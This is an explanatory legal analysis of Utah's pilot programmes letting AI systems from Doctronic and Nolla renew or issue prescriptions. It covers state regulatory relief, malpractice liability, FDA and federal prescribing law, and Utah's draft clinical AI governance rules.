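Schedule A of each contract lists the relief the state grants. In the October 2025 version of Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the Division promises not to act against the AI's renewals or against a provider who is only the named prescriber. The Division also treats the AI as meeting several duties of a telehealth provider, such as documenting the patient's history and symptoms, if the AI follows the agreed workflow. The Division drops the telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient.

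Dropping the duty to keep records could hurt patients who sue, because malpractice cases usually depend on them. Doctronic probably stores its chats anyway, and other laws may give patients access to them. Still, it's unclear why a software company needed an exemption from keeping records.

In Doctronic's pilot, the Division has promised not to enforce licensing standards against a physician who only lends a name. This promise is also broad, because under Utah Code unprofessional conduct includes violating any generally accepted professional or ethical standard of an occupation. The Office tells patients that the licensing standards for clinicians in its pilots are "untouched". That may be true of the standards themselves, but not of their enforcement against these physicians.

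A physician loses this protection by interacting directly with patients or other health care providers, presumably because a physician who talks to a patient is practicing medicine in the ordinary way and should follow the ordinary rules. But this gives a named physician an odd incentive not to phone a patient about a worrying answer, since the call would end a protection the physician could keep by never looking at the case.

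Nolla's contract has its own Schedule A, which does not have to include the same promise. The promise would matter more in Nolla's contract because it would protect a physician named on a patient's first prescription.

None of this relief applies to lawsuits. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion Health's contract in the same way, saying the state waives some enforcement by the Division but no liability if a patient is harmed. Doctronic also agreed to hold the Office and the Division harmless from claims arising out of its work under the contract.

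### What if no physician has seen the patient?

A hypothetical patient joins Nolla in the last stage, when physicians check only a sample of prescriptions. Years ago, an antibiotic gave her severe bowel inflammation. The app asks whether she has a bowel disease, and she answers no because she recovered. The AI prescribes topical clindamycin, which doctors shouldn't give to anyone with her history, and she is hospitalized. Her case isn't in the monthly sample, so the physician named on the prescription doesn't learn about her until a lawyer gets in touch.

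The physician could argue that they had no reason to open the case and so could not have been careless about it. The patient's lawyer would reply that anyone who lets an AI prescribe under their license must make sure it asks the right questions. The dispute would then be over whether a reasonable physician would have accepted a protocol whose questionnaire asked only about current disease.

Nolla would have a weaker defense, since it wrote the questionnaire and can't disclaim liability. It could still blame the patient for her answer. In Utah, a jury normally divides fault among everyone involved, and each defendant pays only its own share. If the jury put 50% of the fault on Nolla, 30% on the physician and 20% on the patient, the patient could recover 80% of her losses. She would get only 30% if Nolla had no money or insurance.

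Many physicians already take responsibility for patients they haven't met by signing standing orders that let nurses or pharmacists give vaccines under a written protocol. But a nurse or pharmacist is trained, can notice something the protocol missed, and has a license to lose. In Nolla's last stage, the only professional whose license is at risk may be a physician who never saw the patient, and even that risk depends on what the Division has promised not to enforce.

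A renewal is easier to defend because a clinician has already diagnosed the condition and chosen the drug. If that diagnosis was wrong, the earlier clinician may share the blame. If the patient's health has changed since, the question is whether Doctronic's AI should have noticed. Renewals still take individual judgment, as the Medical Licensing Board argued and Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) repeated. But in Nolla's last stage, the AI may be the only one to have diagnosed the patient, with no earlier clinician to share responsibility.

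Utah officials are still working out who should be responsible for a wrong prescription. In *Policy Work*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it wants responsibility to depend on who really made the decision, not on who is "easiest to name". The physicians who approve prescriptions in stage one do make the decision, but by the last stage the prescriber of record is often just the easiest person to name.

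One improvement would be to require that the named physician personally approve the treatment protocol and be able to switch the AI off. That physician would then have made a real decision, though about the protocol rather than the patient.

### How would a court decide?

Nobody knows who is responsible, because courts have had few chances to rule on injuries caused by medical AI. In a 2024 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Mello and her Stanford colleague Neel Guha looked for court decisions on injuries involving software and found few that dealt with AI. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Mello, in her commentary on Utah, treated accountability for errors as an open question and called for a clear framework. The law firm Sheppard Mullin also considers the rules unsettled, and its *Testing the Boundaries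 of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that Doctronic's insurance for AI decisions may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility.

Existing law fits stage one fairly well. A physician who approves a bad prescription is liable for malpractice if a reasonable physician would have rejected it. The law fits the last stage less well, because the AI does a physician's work but isn't a physician. A patient could claim that the AI is a defective product, but courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product.

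There is also no agreed standard for how well a medical AI must perform. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

Utah's own thresholds vary too. Legion's AI must agree with physicians more than 98% of the time before it can send renewals directly, while the threshold for Nolla's first prescriptions is 95%. The difference makes sense because antidepressants are riskier than acne creams and mild acne has several acceptable treatments. But a jury can't tell from either number whether a particular mistake was negligent.

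Juries may also judge physicians differently when an AI is involved. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56% sided with the patient. The share rose to 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 49% among those told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

These results suggest that a physician who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong faces more legal risk, unless the jury knows how often the AI is wrong. If Nolla's reviewers worry about that risk, some may approve prescriptions they would otherwise question. That would raise the agreement rate without making the AI better.

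In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Nolla's reviewers could therefore protect themselves, as well as their patients, by making their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

### Does federal law allow AI to prescribe?

The best-known legal criticism of Utah's pilots comes from Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen, who wrote about Doctronic in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*, they accept that autonomous renewals may have benefits "in narrowly defined clinical contexts". But Gerke, a law professor at the university, told its News Bureau that the pilot "might be a violation of the law".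 There are two separate problems.

**Is the software a medical device?** Researchers have asked whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should have reviewed Doctronic's system before patients used it, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. Under federal law, software intended to diagnose or treat disease can be a medical device, and companies need the FDA's permission to sell many such devices. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images, and the FDA's 2022 guidance gave dermatology pictures as an example. The agency loosened that guidance in January 2026, but the exclusion for images comes from the statute.

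Doctronic's AI works mainly from text and pharmacy records, so it may qualify for the exemption while physicians approve each renewal. It would probably lose the exemption once it sent renewals to pharmacies itself, because it would then be doing more than advising a professional.

Nolla's AI diagnoses acne from face scans, so it seems to fall outside the exemption even in stage one. Nolla doesn't appear to have announced any FDA clearance for the app. The problem predates Utah's approval, since the company's 2025 service already used AI to scan patients' skin. The FDA might decide that an acne app poses too little risk to justify enforcement.

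**Does federal law reserve prescribing to licensed humans?** Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Congress added that language in 1951, when all such practitioners were human.

The companies' best argument is that a physician issues each prescription, because it carries a physician's name and license. This is convincing in stage one, when physicians approve every order. It is much weaker once orders go out before any physician has seen them. The argument then depends on whether a physician's approval of a protocol for the AI to follow counts as prescribing.

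A state could try to avoid the problem by licensing the AI itself, since state law determines who has a license under the federal phrase. Utah has ruled out that argument for now, because the Office says its agreements don't license AI companies to practice a regulated profession. That reassures patients but leaves the physician's name as the pilot's main legal support.

Pharmacies also have a stake in this, because federal law treats a drug as misbranded if a pharmacist dispenses it without a valid prescription. The Division's promise not to act doesn't bind federal prosecutors.

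The state responds to these objections that its agreements apply only to Utah's own practice laws and don't interfere with the FDA's authority over drugs, software and devices. The Office also says it coordinates with federal agencies. That explains why Utah isn't overriding federal law, but it doesn't show that the pilots comply with it. The state leaves compliance to the companies. Nolla's contract makes the company responsible for getting any federal permits it needs, except for matters covered by the state's relief.

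Gerke thinks "it all comes down to the FDA". In July, the Associated Press reported that the agency had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. That was three months before Nolla's launch, and it concerned renewals, so we can infer little from it about how the agency would treat an AI that diagnoses from photos. Choosing not to enforce a law also doesn't change the law, and new FDA leadership could decide differently.

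State approval is therefore enough to start the pilot, but not to make it legally secure. I expect the FDA to have more urgent priorities than acne creams, but a company planning to add birth control or antibiotics would be unwise to assume the FDA will tolerate those too.

### Could Congress settle the question?

Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a federal bill, would deal with it directly. The bill would allow AI to prescribe FDA-approved drugs if state law authorizes the AI to prescribe the drug in question, as Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes, and if the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the technology. Utah's agreements might satisfy the state-law condition, but they couldn't satisfy the FDA condition.

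Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which lapses if it isn't passed by early January 2027. Its sponsor evidently thought current law needed clarifying, which somewhat supports Gerke's doubts.

Senator Bill Cassidy released a different proposal for discussion in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft proposes a trial in which Medicare would pay for AI systems that carry out clinical work independently. That could create a much larger market for services like Nolla's, but Medicare payment wouldn't by itself authorize AI to prescribe.

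Another federal program is closer to the approach Gerke's questions suggest. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, chose the company UpDoc for an award of up to $9.2 million to build an autonomous AI agent for heart failure with FDA authorization (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). Heart failure is far more dangerous than acne, so the FDA's involvement matters more. But the award shows that a company can plan for autonomous care and federal review together.

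The White House could also become involved. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to examine state AI laws that conflict with a uniform, lightly regulated national approach. Sheppard Mullin notes that the order doesn't remove states' power to regulate medicine. Utah's pilots loosen rules, so they seem an unlikely target.

Other states are writing their own rules. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them by the end of July, according to Manatt Health figures cited by Tanner. A company that wanted to offer Nolla's service nationally would have to satisfy many regulators, most of whom would give little weight to Utah's approval.

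### What would Utah's draft law change?

On November 24, 2026, the Office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" for the Legislature's 2027 session. It has no bill number, and the Office says it is "not set in stone".

The draft divides systems into three classes. An assistive system waits for a provider's decision, a directive system acts first under an approved protocol, and an integrated autonomous system works without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if the provider has the authority to change or reject the output.

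According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft lists five things that don't count as meaningful review:

1. checking only a sample of the outputs
2. checking an output after it has reached the patient
3. confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
4. letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
5. review by a clinician who has too many cases, too little time or too little information

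The list rules out most of the physician review in the later stages of Utah's own pilots. Here is how they would probably fit the draft's classes:

| Pilot and stage | When physicians review cases | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, first phase | Before every renewal | Assistive |
| Doctronic, after the first phase | Afterward, and eventually only a sample | Directive at first, then autonomous |
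| Nolla, stage one | Before every prescription | Assistive |
| Nolla, stage two | Afterward, for every prescription | Directive, but arguably autonomous |
| Nolla, stage three | Afterward, for a sample | Autonomous |

Doctronic was still in its first phase on November 4, when Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner authorized every request. The report also suggests the pilot continued after its first term ended in October.

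Nolla's second stage is hard to classify because the definitions overlap. The AI is directive because it sends the prescription under a protocol before a physician looks at it. It also counts as autonomous because a check after the prescription has gone out isn't meaningful review. The overlap may not matter much, because both kinds of system would need a regulatory mitigation agreement to operate, and the draft's liability rule for systems that act before review would apply to both.

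Stage one is assistive only if Nolla's physicians meaningfully review each case. Their approval wouldn't count as meaningful review if they had only 30 seconds per case or photos too blurred to judge. To enforce this requirement, the state would have to measure how long they spend on each case.

The draft would also treat whoever controls a system that acts before review as a health care provider, so a patient could sue them for malpractice. Nonalgorithmic reports that the developer would count as a controller, as would anyone else with the power to set up, steer, limit or switch off the system. The patient could collect full damages from any one of them.

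This would be a big improvement for the hypothetical patient with bowel inflammation. She could sue Nolla for malpractice without showing that its software was a defective product. She could also collect all the damages from any controller that had the money, instead of a separate share from each. The named physician would be a controller if they could switch off the AI, but perhaps not if they only lent their name. This approach is much closer to the Office's aim of putting responsibility where the decision was made.

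Physicians who review a case first would get some protection. If a clinician acted on a wrong AI output, a court would presume the clinician had met the standard of care, as long as nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Neither using AI nor declining to use it would by itself count as negligence.

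This could leave a gap in stage one. Suppose the AI mistakes rosacea for acne and the reviewers can't detect the error from the photos. The presumption would protect the physicians, and the special rule for controllers wouldn't apply to Nolla because the AI only made a recommendation. The patient could still sue Nolla, since the presumption doesn't protect developers, but would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product law. Legislators could close the gap by making the developer liable whenever the presumption protects the clinician.

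The draft would also bar any mitigation agreement from waiving malpractice liability. The Office says its current agreements don't waive it, but the draft would bind future officials too. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, the ban doesn't cover professional discipline, so the Division might still be able to promise not to discipline a named prescriber.

If the Legislature passes a version of the draft in early 2027, the law could take effect during Nolla's first year. Under Nolla's contract, if a change in the law affects whether any of the contract's terms are enforceable, the Office can require the parties to amend it, and the state's relief continues until they do. If they can't agree on an amendment, the contract ends.
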